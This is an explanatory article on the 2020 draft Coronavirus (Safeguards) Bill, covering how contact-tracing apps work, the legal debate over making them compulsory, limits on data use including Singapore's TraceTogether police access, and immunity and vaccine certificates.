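# Lilian Edwards and the draft Coronavirus (Safeguards) Bill for contact-tracing apps

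## The NHSX app and the origin of the bill

The Coronavirus (Safeguards) Bill 2020 (the "safeguards bill") is a model bill, a draft Act that people outside government publish in the hope that Parliament will take it up. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, and a group of co-authors put it online in April 2020, while the UK government was building a phone app to trace the contacts of people with Covid-19. The bill would have stopped the state, employers and businesses from forcing anyone to use such an app, and would have restricted what anyone could do with its data. It also covered immunity certificates, which are documents or digital credentials stating that the holder is probably immune. Nobody introduced the bill in Parliament. The government maintained that it didn't need a new law, and in May 2020 it rejected a related bill from a parliamentary committee for the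 same reason.

### How a contact-tracing app works

In ordinary contact tracing, a health worker asks an infected person whom they have been near, then phones those people. This method misses strangers, and it was also slow for Covid-19, which people can pass on before they feel ill. An app could warn contacts at once. Christophe Fraser, an Oxford epidemiologist who advised the app's developers, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that manual tracing would probably not reach infected contacts before they became infectious (*UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020).

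Suppose two strangers, Priya and Tom, sit at neighbouring tables in a café for half an hour, both with the app on their phones. Each phone uses Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio that draws little power, to send out a random-looking number. Each phone also logs the numbers it receives, with an estimate of distance and duration. Neither log contains a name. Two days later Tom starts to cough and reports it in the app. The two main designs work in much the same way up to this point but differ in what Tom's phone does next, as Michael Veale, who co-wrote the bill, explained to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in *The Government's response to Covid-19* (2020).

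In a centralised design, Tom's phone uploads the numbers it has received, including Priya's. Only the central server can turn those numbers back into a lasting identifier for each device. The server then works out how risky each encounter was and sends Priya's phone a warning.

In a decentralised design, Tom's phone uploads only the numbers it sent out. Every other phone with the app downloads that list and checks it against its own log. Priya's phone finds a match and warns her. The server has no record that Tom and Priya were near each other, or that Priya was warned.

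Manual tracers ask whether two people spent fifteen minutes less than two metres apart or talked face to face. The app can measure only the strength of a radio signal and how long it lasts, so its designers must pick a threshold for what counts as a contact.

Both people in an encounter also need to have the app. UK Human Rights Blog's *What are the data privacy considerations of Contact Tracing Apps?* (2020) calculates that if 40% of the population installs it, the chance that both people have it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Modellers working for the government thought the app could suppress the epidemic if 56% of the population used it, according to the timeline in PETRAS's *COVID-19 Digital Contact Tracing UK* (2020). By the same calculation, that would cover only about 31% of encounters. The calculation assumes that users and non-users mix at random, which they surely did not. The project therefore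 depended on persuading most of the country to install a government tracking tool voluntarily, which is why arguments about trust recur throughout what follows.

### What the choice of design put at stake

Veale described three dangers in the centralised design. The server accumulates a map of who meets whom, with families, workplaces and political groups visible as clusters. Whoever controls the server could also put a receiver at a passport booth, for example, match one number to a named traveller and recognise that person's phone for days or weeks afterwards. The third danger is function creep, the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than the original one. Because the identifiers last, a later update could tie them to passport or national insurance numbers and give each person a risk score to show on demand.

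Each user's contact log stayed on their phone until they reported symptoms and agreed to upload it, as Matthew Gould, the chief executive of the unit building the app, told both committees. Some accounts at the time overstated the size of the central database. The UK Human Rights Blog, for example, described it as recording every contact between all users.

Gould's case for centralising was mostly epidemiological. With the data in one place, his team could learn which kinds of contact led to infection and adjust the threshold. It could also look for suspicious patterns of false reports, and release people from isolation if the person who had triggered their warning later tested negative. Veale doubted the argument about false reports, because a large fraud might show up but an attempt to send one particular neighbour into isolation would not. Lynskey and Veale told the human rights committee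 in *Supplementary Written Evidence* that decentralised systems could withdraw mistaken warnings too.

They said that such systems could serve epidemiologists too, but Gould had better evidence on this point. Fraser was also advising Switzerland, which had chosen a decentralised app, and he had not yet found a way to check whether its warnings were going to the right people. The NHSX app's ethics board later raised the same concern about the decentralised app that replaced it.

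### NHSX's plans in spring 2020

NHSX, the unit responsible for digital technology in the English health service, first met Fraser's group about an app on 7 March 2020. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, announced the project on 12 April. On 23 April about 300 personnel and family members tried the app in a simulated shopping trip at RAF Leeming, an air force base. On 4 May NHSX was about to begin a public trial on the Isle of Wight for people over 16.

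The design was centralised. The app asked for the first half of the user's postcode and recorded the make and model of the phone. The phone deleted its log on a rolling 28-day cycle, but users could not get data erased once they had uploaded it. Gould expected later versions to ask volunteers for the location of their contacts as well.

NHSX also let users report their own symptoms, without a test. The Independent described the result as a two-colour system, amber for a contact with symptoms and red for one with a positive test. Testing was scarce, and according to the NHSX Ethics Advisory Board's *Report on the work of the Ethics Advisory Group to NHSx* (2020), officials at the start of April expected the app to lead the national response, with mass testing and manual tracing to follow. Given that expectation, a centralised, symptom-based app may have looked like the only plausible option.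 Fraser's simulations also supported using reported symptoms, since waiting for test results gave the virus time to spread. But self-reporting meant that a mistaken or malicious report could send other people home, and this was the main worry for most participants in the focus groups that NHSX commissioned.

The app also had a practical problem, because Apple's software restricts what an app can do over Bluetooth while the phone is locked. Lynskey and Veale wrote on 6 May that two locked iPhones running the NHSX app appeared not to recognise each other unless a nearby Android phone woke them up, so contacts between iPhone users might have gone unrecorded. Apple and Google had announced on 10 April that they would build support for decentralised contact-tracing apps into their systems, but the NHSX app was centralised. NHSX abandoned it on 18 June, and a decentralised app replaced it in September.

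The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, doubted that the first app should have reached a trial. Its *Provisos for a Contact Tracing App* (2020) repeated the institute's finding from April that the technical limits and social risks of digital tracing outweighed its value to the crisis response.

Ministers were considering immunity certificates in the same weeks but disclosed little about them. Open Rights Group's *Contact tracing and immunity passports must respect privacy* treats them as a government plan that the public knew even less about than the app. The science did not yet support them. Danny Altmann, an immunologist at Imperial College London, told the Science and Technology Committee that a positive antibody test shows that someone has been exposed to the virus, but not whether they are protected against reinfection.

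### Data protection law, and the forms a rule can take

The app was subject to existing data protection law, which in 2020 consisted of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted while the UK was an EU member, and the Data Protection Act 2018. This law covers personal data, meaning information about anyone whom the holder or somebody else could reasonably identify. An organisation must collect such data for specific, stated purposes and must not reuse it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation). It must collect no more than those purposes need (data minimisation). Before any high-risk use, it must write an impact assessment that sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. The Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, can investigate, carry out audits and order an organisation to stop using personal data.

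Replacing a name with a code does not take data outside these rules. Gould seemed unsure of this when he told the human rights committee on 4 May that the uploads were "not" personal data but pseudonymous data. Lynskey and Veale pointed out two days later that pseudonymous data are personal data, as NHSX's own ethics board had done on 30 April. The impact assessment was late. On 29 April a group of 177 security and privacy researchers called on NHSX to publish one immediately, and on 4 May, with the Isle of Wight trial about to start, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, was still waiting to see it.

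The dispute behind the safeguards bill is whether these general principles were enough, and it depends partly on what kind of rule could supplement them. An Act of Parliament, or primary legislation, is debated and voted on in both Houses. It can bind ministers, employers and shopkeepers, courts enforce it, and only Parliament can repeal it. Regulations are also law, but a minister makes them under powers granted by an earlier Act, usually faster and with much less scrutiny. The lockdown rules of 2020 were regulations. A ministerial promise may carry political weight, but it is not law, so generally nobody can go to court if it is broken, and the next minister can drop it.

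Gould had said that NHSX would delete or fully anonymise all the data at the end of the crisis. On 4 May, Joanna Cherry, an MP on the committee, asked whether this assurance would be written into law. "It is a commitment that we are making," Gould replied. Pressed on what legal guarantee people would have, he said that the legal basis for holding the data would change once the emergency ended, and Denham added that the 2018 Act already covered deletion. This answers the concern about deletion, but it does not help someone whose employer insists on the app. Denham accepted that rights other than privacy might need protecting.

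### The authors and the text

Edwards was professor of law, innovation and society at Newcastle. She appeared alongside Gould and Fraser before the Science and Technology Committee on 28 April as the bill's lead author. Weinberg (2020), in *Parliament must legislate on the government’s plans for contact tracing apps*, quotes her warning the committee of a "mass land grab in extensive state surveillance".

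Two days later she attended her first meeting of the NHSX Ethics Advisory Board, which wanted a lawyer. From then on she was both an adviser to the project and a critic of its legal basis. The bill was already public when she joined, so it did not draw on inside knowledge from the board. She also did not help to write the board's main advice, a letter of 24 April that gave the app conditional support. The board advised on how to build the app ethically and had no remit to ask whether to build it. By its own account, it did not explore function creep, a major concern of the bill, in any detail.

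Veale, a lecturer in digital rights and regulation at University College London, was the main legal researcher on DP-3T (Decentralised Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing), a protocol that researchers from several European universities published in early April as an alternative to central databases. Apple and Google drew on it, and by December 2020 at least 65 official apps used it, according to University College London's *Enabling privacy-preserving COVID-19 proximity tracing globally and protecting citizens from surveillance overreach*. The university produced that document to show the impact of its own research, so its claims about influence call for some caution. Orla Lynskey, an associate professor of law at the London School of Economics, was another co-author of the bill and gave evidence with Veale on 4 May. The Information Law and Policy Centre (ILPC) at the University of London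 also contributed, according to ILPC's *The Coronavirus (Safeguards) Bill 2020* (2020).

PETRAS, a UK research network on connected devices, dates the bill's first version to 13 April 2020, the day after Hancock's announcement, and lists a later version of 6 May. By 21 April the Biometrics Commissioner, who oversaw police use of DNA and fingerprints, had cited the bill in a statement calling for Parliament to set limits on Covid surveillance. The Open Rights Group urged opposition parties to back it or something similar, though this was not quite an outside endorsement, since Edwards and Veale both sat on the group's advisory council.

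Despite Veale's interest in DP-3T, the bill prescribes no technical design and would not have forced NHSX to change the design of its app. It would have applied to a centralised or a decentralised app. Its safeguards add to data protection law and leave the GDPR's general rules unchanged, although a few clauses sharpen rights that the GDPR already grants, such as access and erasure. The bill is neutral on design because the problem it addresses arises with either kind of app. A decentralised app keeps a user's warning off the government's server, but the warning is still on the user's phone, and a restaurant or an employer can ask to see it.

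## A right not to carry a phone or use the app

Edwards and her co-authors wrote the bill's central rule, non-compulsion, to stop demands of that kind and any penalty for refusing them. The rule has two clauses, one absolute and one open to exceptions. *Karta praw* (Edwards, 2020) sets out both as they stood on 21 April 2020, in a Polish translation by Jędrzej Niklas of Cardiff University. Niklas simplified some passages, so the English may differ in detail.

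### What the two clauses forbid

Clause 1 protects people who have no device that can run the app, or who can't ensure that their device is always with them or in the vehicle they are travelling in, switched on and working, with signal, Bluetooth and some battery. For these reasons alone, nobody could impose criminal or civil sanctions on them, restrict their liberty, or threaten to do either. Nor could anyone deny them their public, contractual, employment or human rights, their immigration status, or benefits, immunities and opportunities. The clause has no exceptions, so an employer could not dismiss someone merely for forgetting her phone or letting its battery run out.

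Clause 3 bars the same penalties and denials when a person has a phone but refuses or fails to install the app or show its messages or status, or disables or deletes it. It also forbids discrimination on these grounds under the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main anti-discrimination statute. It is hard to see what this adds, since refusing an app is not a characteristic the Act protects.

Both clauses specify who is protected but not who might penalise them, so they would have bound a landlord or a supermarket as much as the police. They cover symptom trackers as well as contact-tracing apps. The definition of an app includes code that a manufacturer builds into a phone's operating system, so it would probably have covered the Apple and Google software. Anyone who thought somebody had infringed these rights could have complained to a tribunal.

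Clause 3 does allow some requirements to install, keep or show the app. The organisation responsible for the data must first have issued the policy document that the Data Protection Act calls for when sensitive data are involved. The requirement itself must then meet four conditions:

- it is public;
- its purpose is to diagnose, contain, treat, research or reduce Covid-19;
- it is necessary and proportionate to that purpose;
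- it lasts no longer than the purpose needs.

Anyone judging whether a requirement is lawful must also weigh how accurate the app's data are, where they came from and how much they matter to the public interest. The clause gives ministers no role. An employer could decide for itself that its policy was lawful, but would have to defend that decision if a worker complained.

A parent or guardian could install the app on a child's phone, but a child mature enough to understand the consequences could object or delete it. The bill treats 13 as old enough. People who innocently or carelessly gave the app false or incomplete information would commit no offence, though this protection does not cover deliberate lies. The protection mattered because the app relied on self-reported symptoms.

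### What existing law left open

According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Contact tracing* (2020), Edwards argued at a webinar on 13 May that data protection law did not stop employers from requiring staff to install the NHSX app, and that a private employer was free to turn away applicants who lacked it. Simon Murray, a barrister, thought the Equality Act would not help staff or applicants either, because coronavirus infection is not a protected ground.

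Murray's answer may be slightly too pessimistic. The Act also restricts indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification. A compulsory app would disadvantage older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. But a thirty-year-old with a new phone who distrusted the app would have no such claim. The bill would also have made past or present coronavirus status a protected characteristic, but that would not have helped someone who merely lacked the app. Clauses 1 and 3 were meant to protect people in that position.

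Lynskey and Veale identified a narrower problem with data protection law. A guard who glances at a worker's screen is arguably not "processing" personal data, because the guard uses no automated system and adds nothing to a file. The firm would then not be a data controller, the organisation the law holds responsible. The worker has lost some privacy, but the Information Commissioner might have no authority to act.

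A defender of the existing law could reply that the GDPR already deals with pressure, because consent is valid only if it is freely given. The regulation discourages relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when the controller is a public authority. Harris (2020), in *Will the government's contact tracing app be legal?*, agrees that coercion would cast doubt on consent as a justification for the app's automated warnings.

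The argument from consent works against the wrong party. The health service, which runs the app, would lose its legal basis, while the firm that made the threat would face no claim and the worker would still be out of a job. Open Rights Group's *Response to the JCHR draft Digital Contact Tracing (Data Protection) Bill* (2020) pointed out that NHSX appeared to rely on public health grounds as well as consent, so the health service might not even lose its basis. The argument works better against a firm that copies each worker's status into a personnel file, because that firm is processing health data, and consent from staff who fear for their jobs would rarely make the processing lawful.

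In late April, the government was asked in a parliamentary question what it would do to ensure that businesses did not penalise people who didn't use the app. Scully (2020), in *Contact Tracing*, replied for the business department with three assurances, none of which restrains businesses: participation would be voluntary, an ethical advisory board would monitor the app, and the app would comply with data protection law.

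Harris had some reason to think the danger was real. NHS workers had reportedly faced eviction in March over fears of infection, so a landlord might well ask tenants to use the app. An Australian employer had tried to make its staff use one before new rules there stopped it. According to *A privacy and security analysis of early-deployed COVID-19 contact tracing Android apps*, India made its app mandatory for federal employees and food delivery workers, and Singapore did the same for migrant workers. These government orders are weak evidence of what British firms would have done.

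### The argument from trust to uptake

The authors defended non-compulsion partly as a matter of fairness and partly as a condition of the app's success. The practical argument, pieced together from Edwards, in *Apps, Politics, and Power*, and from her co-authors' evidence, has four steps:

1. The app needs a large share of the population to use it.
2. People will use it only if they trust it.
3. They will trust it only if its use is voluntary.
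4. Its use will be voluntary only if the law restrains employers and businesses as well as the state.

Nobody involved disputed that uptake mattered. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Fraser told the Science and Technology Committee that if few other measures were in force, roughly 60% of the population would need to use the app and follow its instructions to stop the epidemic from growing. But University College London cites September 2020 research that found tracing apps could reduce cases and deaths at any level of uptake.

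Gould told the same committee that the desired level of downloads would be "tough" to reach, and that NHSX would have to earn and keep people's trust to get there. Lynskey was more cautious, telling the Joint Committee on Human Rights that trust "might" increase uptake. Edwards cites a survey of people who had signed up for news about Covid-19, in which around 82% were prepared to wear a face mask but fewer than half would download the app. The figures don't separate reluctance caused by distrust from reluctance caused by indifference or an old phone.

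The step from trust to voluntary use is the most open to attack, because compulsion could also get an app onto phones. Edwards raised this objection herself, asking whether coercion could be justified if the social good required maximum uptake. She answered that compulsion might destroy trust and lead users to supply "false and partial data".

The NHSX design supports this answer to some extent. A firm can easily check at the gate that a worker has installed the app, but it can't easily check that she carries her phone all day, leaves Bluetooth on and reports a cough, and the app does very little unless she does all three. If her manager inspects the app every morning, she has a good reason to hide a cough, since reporting it could send her and half her shift home. This argument rests on incentives, though, and Edwards offers no measurements of how coerced users behaved.

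A minister can promise that the state won't compel anyone to use the app, but that promise doesn't bind private employers. Open Rights Group argued that even scattered cases of employers forcing the app on staff would spread through the news and word of mouth, and put off people whose own employers hadn't done so. That seems plausible, but a law would help only if people knew about it, or if enough firms obeyed it to keep such stories from starting.

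Clause 1 needs a different defence, because promising not to penalise people without smartphones will not persuade them to install an app. Edwards put this group at 20% of the UK population. She noted that old people were prominent among those who struggled with the technology, and that they had the most to gain from controlling the virus. *The ethics and value of contact tracing apps* adds refugees and homeless people, who may lack a phone or have experienced abusive surveillance. An employer or landlord who insisted on the app would exclude such people for a reason unrelated to whether they are infectious.

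Fairness also supports clause 3. Edwards thought, on what she called anecdotal evidence, that ethnic minorities, religious groups and people anxious about their immigration or self-employed status would worry most about installing the app. She expected gig workers to suffer most if employers abused the app. An employer could also use a refusal as a pretext to dismiss workers whom it could not lawfully dismiss for the real reason.

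### The employer, the shop and the waiting room

The warehouse's policy would easily meet some of clause 3's conditions, because the firm can publish it, limit it in time and give Covid as the reason. It would be harder to show that the policy is necessary. The app warns people only after they have met an infected worker, so it does not keep her out of the building, and a firm with fixed shifts already knows roughly who worked beside whom. A bus company would have a better case, because its drivers meet strangers all day. Making staff show their status would be harder to justify than making them install the app, because the clause requires attention to accuracy, and a clear screen meant only that none of a person's recorded contacts had yet reported symptoms.

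The clause protects workers who refuse the app, but not those who want to keep it on. A firm short of staff might prefer fewer warnings and could tell people to switch their phones off during shifts.

The bill does not clearly stop a shop from turning away customers without the app. Clause 3 lists rights, benefits and opportunities that nobody may deny, but it does not mention access to places, and a customer generally has no right to enter a shop. She would have to argue that she had lost an "opportunity", or that the condition of entry was an unlawful requirement in itself. Open Rights Group's later adaptation of the clause covers shops by adding access to any place otherwise open to the public. In any case, the shop would struggle to prove necessity, because the bill defines a contact as 15 minutes within two metres and few shoppers spend that long beside the same stranger.

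Some patients in a GP's waiting room are ill, and Edwards told the webinar that a requirement to have the app on one's phone might be proportionate there. Clause 1 would still oblige the practice to admit a patient who had no smartphone or whose battery was flat. The practice could turn away only a patient who had brought a working phone and refused the app, and that patient could probably get round the rule by coming back without the phone. The exception would be difficult to enforce, and enforcing it would mean turning away someone who needed a doctor.

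Deciding such cases one at a time leaves workers and patients unsure of their rights. In May 2020 Open Rights Group proposed adding a version of clause 3 to the parliamentary committee's bill. Veale and Rachel Coldicutt, two of the Safeguards Bill's co-authors, were among those who signed the proposal. This version drops the four conditions and allows exceptions only if a secretary of state sets them out in regulations. It still allows no exceptions to the protection for people without a phone.

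This helps the worker at the gate, because her employer can no longer decide that its own policy is proportionate, and she can refuse until a minister makes an exception. But the proposed wording does not require the minister's exceptions to be necessary, proportionate or temporary. A government worried about low uptake could exempt every workplace with one set of regulations. Courts could review those regulations against human rights law, but the guarantee would still depend heavily on ministers, who have the strongest reason to weaken it. Requiring the regulations to meet the bill's four conditions would have kept the rule clear while limiting the minister's power.

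### Uptake of the app that launched without the law

The app that replaced NHSX's first version in September 2020 is a partial test of the argument, because Parliament had passed no rule against compulsion. By 31 December people had downloaded it more than 21 million times, equivalent to about 44% of adults in England and Wales by University College London's count. Downloads overstate use, because some people delete an app or never switch it on. Even if every download were an active user, both people would have had the app in only about 19% of encounters between adults (0.44 × 0.44).

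The app nevertheless seems to have worked. In a February 2021 statistical analysis reported by University College London, Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues estimated that it had averted about 594,000 cases. They also suggested that each 1% increase in users could reduce infections by 2.3%. The university gives no margin of error, and any such estimate depends on separating the app's effect from the effect of its users' existing caution.

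These figures count against the strictest version of the argument, that people would shun an app without legal protection and that an app with less than 60% uptake would fail. They are consistent with a milder claim, that a law would have raised uptake further. Italy's experience gives some reason to doubt that claim. Edwards names Italy among the countries that had begun to legislate for voluntary use, and downloads there had reached only about 27% of adults by December, though Italy and Britain differed in many other ways. The British figures also do not show how the spring app would have fared. By September the design was decentralised, which removed one source of distrust, and the app also let people check in to venues and order tests. Either change could have attracted users who might otherwise have needed a law to persuade them.

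The evidence on trust is mixed. Dawda, Allsopp and colleagues (2021), in *Tech-Driven Approaches to Public Health*, report that in the trial of August 2020, 51% of white respondents downloaded the app but only 33% of respondents from Black, Asian and other minority ethnic groups did. That fits what Edwards expected. But the government's evaluation put all minorities into one category, and access to phones, digital skills or doubts about whether the app worked could explain part of the gap. Dawda and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the public may have been more willing to accept intrusive measures, including location tracking, than officials expected. Pajuste (2025) lists privacy concerns and public distrust among the reasons Western tracing apps in general failed, but the claim that they failed is hard to reconcile with the estimate for this app.

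Dawda and colleagues discuss risks of the launched app, including exclusion, cyber security and the difficulty of proving a benefit, but they do not mention pressure from employers. Such pressure may have been rare, but it would also have been easy to miss, because an employer who made workers use the app broke no specific rule, and a worker who gave in had nowhere obvious to report it.

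## Limits on the data and on immunity certificates

People who use the app, willingly or under pressure, give it information about their health and the people they meet. Clause 4 of the bill limits what anyone may do with that information. In the April version, translated in Edwards, the clause covers data showing that a person may be infected, that they have been in contact with someone who may be infected, or where they have been.

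### Sharing, anonymisation and deletion

Clause 4 allows these data to be shared or processed only to diagnose, contain, treat, research or reduce Covid-19. The drafters' summary of the bill instead limits who may receive personal data to the NHS and coronavirus researchers, unless the data have been securely anonymised. A private firm forecasting infections for a council has a permitted purpose under clause 4, but the summary might exclude it because it is not part of the NHS and may not count as a researcher.

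Data protection law already banned reusing data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but compatibility is a matter of judgement, and the 2018 Act lifts the ban where it would hinder the detection of crime. Veale told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that even with the NHS in charge of the data, other agencies could obtain them under the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs state surveillance, or through ordinary data-sharing within government. He suggested "hard legal limits", such as a rule that the Home Office could not have the data, to reassure communities that might otherwise avoid the app. Clause 4 replaces the judgement about compatibility with a closed list of permitted purposes and binds everyone who handles the data.

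The clause protects only personal data, so its reach depends on when data stop being personal. In Priya and Tom's café example, under the centralised design, Tom's upload contains numbers from Priya's phone, and so does an upload that one of her colleagues makes a week later. Because the server can trace all these numbers to the same phone, it can join the two uploads into a map centred on Priya's phone. Nobody has entered her name, but one sighting of the phone that identified her would link her name to the whole map. Veale wrote in *Data Justice and COVID-19*, a 2020 collection edited by Linnet Taylor and colleagues, that such systems in effect "broadcast an ID card that only the state can read".

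These data are pseudonymous, so they are still personal data. To make them anonymous, NHSX would have had to destroy the identifiers and the links between them. It might have kept only a daily count of risky contacts in each district. Adding location data would have made anonymisation harder. Lynskey pointed out to the committee that a user who reveals where she was also reveals where her contacts were, without their agreement.

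The 2018 Act already made it an offence to re-identify people from de-identified data without the permission of the organisation that had de-identified the data, but it did not require anyone to check the anonymisation before the data went out. Under the bill, regulations would have set the technical and organisational methods for anonymisation, and the authors' summary adds a code of conduct for certifying the result. Such a check was needed. Chowdhury, Coldicutt and colleagues (2020), in *Written evidence from Open Rights Group, Article 19, Index on Censorship*, worried that NHSX might be relying too heavily on its data being anonymous when the data were only pseudonymous, a confusion Gould had also shown before the committee.

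Clause 4 allows data to be shared without restriction once they are truly anonymous. University College London says one concern behind the bill is that even anonymous movement records could be used to monitor whole populations for reasons unrelated to Covid. The clause does not prevent this. For example, police could use district counts to decide which districts to watch, even though the counts would not show whether a particular person had been to a protest.

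The GDPR already let organisations keep identifiable data only for as long as their purpose required, with an exception for research in the public interest. Gould told the committee that the NHS could retain uploaded data for such research, or to plan and deliver services. Planning services has no obvious end. Clause 4 requires data to be deleted or anonymised once the purpose is achieved, and at the latest when the emergency is over. Edwards's chapter in the same collection as Veale's gives a much shorter limit of 28 days, which may come from a later draft. Either deadline would limit research, because researchers could not go back years later to link a person's exposure to a lasting illness unless they had collected the data separately.

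Two smaller rules also build on the GDPR. Under the GDPR, organisations did not have to publish their impact assessments. The bill would have opened each one to public consultation for two weeks after completion, though it does not clearly require the app's launch to wait for the responses. The GDPR restricts decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. NHSX could have argued that a warning to stay at home was only advice, not a decision. The bill rules out that argument by treating every contact-tracing app as making such decisions.

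### Police access in Singapore

Function creep is hard to catch by inspecting a system at launch. Veale told the committee that an audit of the app's code is only a snapshot, and that the public was worried about what came later. He wanted NHSX to publish a plan showing which data it might add and who might get access. Access can also widen without any change to the code, as it did in Singapore.

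Singapore's app, TraceTogether, used a centralised design, and the government also handed out small Bluetooth tokens that did the same job. Smart Nation's *Digital tools for effective contact tracing*, an official document, assured users that the data would "only be used to fight COVID-19 pandemic". Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told a press conference in June 2020 that the data were "purely for contact tracing. Period." Vulcan Post (2021) recalled his statement when the promise was broken.

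On 4 January 2021, a minister told Singapore's Parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let the police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether's (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day another minister, Balakrishnan, explained that the police could order a person to hand over a phone or token. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). Malay Mail (2021) reported that the police had used the data once, in a murder investigation.

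This was an unusual case of function creep because nobody had decided to extend the system. The police power predated the app, so the assurance had been wrong from the start.

The government admitted its error and promised a law on 8 January, in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). Parliament passed it on 2 February under an urgent procedure. According to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal Digital* (2021), public agencies may use personal contact-tracing data only for contact tracing, or to investigate and prosecute seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. These limits override any other written law. An official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to 20,000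 Singapore dollars, two years in prison or both. The limits also cover data collected before the law began, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021).

Taken alone, clause 4 of the safeguards bill would have forbidden what the Singapore police did when they used contact-tracing data in a murder investigation. The clause allows the data to be used only for controlling disease, with no exception for the police. It also covers data that the app has collected but not uploaded, so the police could not avoid it by demanding the phone itself.

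However, nothing in the translated clause gives it priority over other Acts, and Singapore's assurance failed because of the same gap. English courts usually let a later, specific statute prevail over an earlier, general one, so the older police powers would probably have given way. But the clause also confirms that the 2018 Act applies to the app's data, and the police might have relied on that Act's exemption for crime. That argument should fail, because the exemption lifts only the duties in data protection law and doesn't affect a separate ban. Still, a court might have had to settle the point after the police had already looked at the data. A one-sentence override like Singapore's would have removed the doubt.

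Whether the ban should be total is a separate question. Balakrishnan argued that it is unreasonable to put a whole class of data out of the police's reach when lives are at stake, and that bank and phone records have no such protection, though they can also be highly sensitive. The reply is that people will open bank accounts anyway, whereas a voluntary app may lose users who fear the police. Singapore's figures give that reply little support. The government put participation at 78% the day after the disclosure and at more than 80% four weeks later. But the later figure counts everyone who had ever downloaded the app or collected a token, so it would not fall if people switched off the app or stopped carrying the token. The police used the data in one inquiry, into a murder, in the first nine months or so, which also suggests that they would have lost little under a complete ban.

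### Certificates and the internal passport

*COVID-19 legal opinion* noted that the UK government had announced on 2 April 2020 that it intended to develop immunity certificates, but that no proposals had followed. By June the public debate had settled on an app that would combine a biometric identity check with an antibody result, according to the government's advisory body on data ethics (CDEI, 2020). The holder might then return to work while others stayed at home.

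Edwards wrote that the "very purpose" of an immunity certificate is to discriminate. She asked whether the law should prevent certificates from becoming, in effect, "a new digital ID card and internal passport" by accident. Clause 5 of the bill addresses this by allowing only police and prison officers to demand a certificate as a condition of leaving home, entering a public space or using transport. Anyone who demands one for any other activity must meet the conditions clause 3 sets for insisting on the app, including necessity and proportionality. Anyone refused a certificate by a public body can ask for a review.

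The exception for the police fits poorly with the aim, because a certificate that only the police can inspect is still an internal passport. A bus driver could not turn away a passenger for lacking a certificate, but a police officer at the bus stop could, and clause 5 does not require the officer's demand to pass the test of necessity. The officer would still need a power from another law, since clause 5 grants none.

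A flat ban on compulsion would suit an app better than a certificate. The app would still work for everyone who chose to run it, and a shop that couldn't see a customer's screen would lose very little information about whether she was infectious. A certificate is useless if nobody may ask for it. It can also restore rights by releasing people from restrictions that no longer serve a purpose in their case. Edwards and her co-authors chose not to ban it for that reason and because it might help to restart the economy, though she admits that they "felt uncertain" about their choices.

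In 2020 the necessity requirement might have effectively banned immunity certificates anyway. A positive antibody test did not show that its holder was protected, as Altmann had told MPs, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exit through the App Store?* argued in April that certificates should wait for reliable tests of immunity. Even a fairly good test would have been misleading while few people had caught the virus. Suppose 5% of a town of 10,000 had been infected, and the test detected 95% of them but also gave a positive result to 2% of everyone else. It would correctly identify 475 people and wrongly identify 190. Nearly three in ten certificates would go to people who had never had Covid and might then take more risks. An employer would have struggled to show that such a certificate was necessary for controlling the disease.

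The certificate rules also seem to clash with the bill's change to the Equality Act. Clause 6 would protect people against discrimination for having had the virus or not having had it. Under that Act, an employer generally cannot justify treating someone worse directly because of a protected characteristic, except age. A hospital that kept never-infected nurses off a Covid ward might therefore satisfy clause 5 but still break the Equality Act. The bill needed to specify which rule applied.

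### Vaccine passports and the NHS COVID Pass

Vaccines changed the evidence, and in spring 2021 the government consulted on certificates showing vaccination or a recent test. In *The Great Vaccination Passports Debate*, Edwards noted that the vaccines minister had explicitly denied such plans only a month or two earlier. She thought the first question should have been whether a scheme was desirable at all, but the consultation did not include it.

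Her answer depended on how the passports would be used. She thought passports for international travel were coming whatever Britain decided. Pubs, cinemas and sports grounds were "desirable" services that nobody has a fundamental right to enter in person, so a passport might be proportionate there if it met the safeguards bill's test. For work, education, public services and public transport, she and her colleagues did not think it would ever be necessary or proportionate to shut people out entirely because of their health status. Her position on work had hardened since clause 5, which had left employers free to argue that such exclusion was necessary and proportionate.

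She doubted the scheme even for pubs, concluding, "We are on the whole unconvinced." Staff would have to confront customers, venues would have to pay for checks, and the young people most likely to go clubbing would be the last to get their vaccines. The scheme might bring only brief benefits but leave a permanent identity system.

Irene Pietropaoli, a human rights researcher who worked with Edwards on the consultation response, argued that because a negative test was valid for only about 72 hours, a worker who had to show a certificate every day would in practice have to get vaccinated. In *Getting Digital Health Passports Right?*, she cited a London plumbing company that planned to write vaccination into its contracts. She wanted the bill's test to apply to private schemes as well as public ones, with a tribunal or regulator to hear challenges. She also wanted an Act under which any state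 scheme would end when the emergency ended, unless both Houses voted to continue it.

The scheme that followed, the NHS COVID Pass, began in May 2021 as proof of vaccination for travellers, and venues could later ask for it voluntarily. On 15 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, England made it compulsory for entry to nightclubs and large events. Visitors could show proof of vaccination or a recent negative test. MPs had approved the regulations, made under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, the day before they took effect. The requirement ended on 27 January 2022. Wales had its own rules from October 2021 to February 2022.

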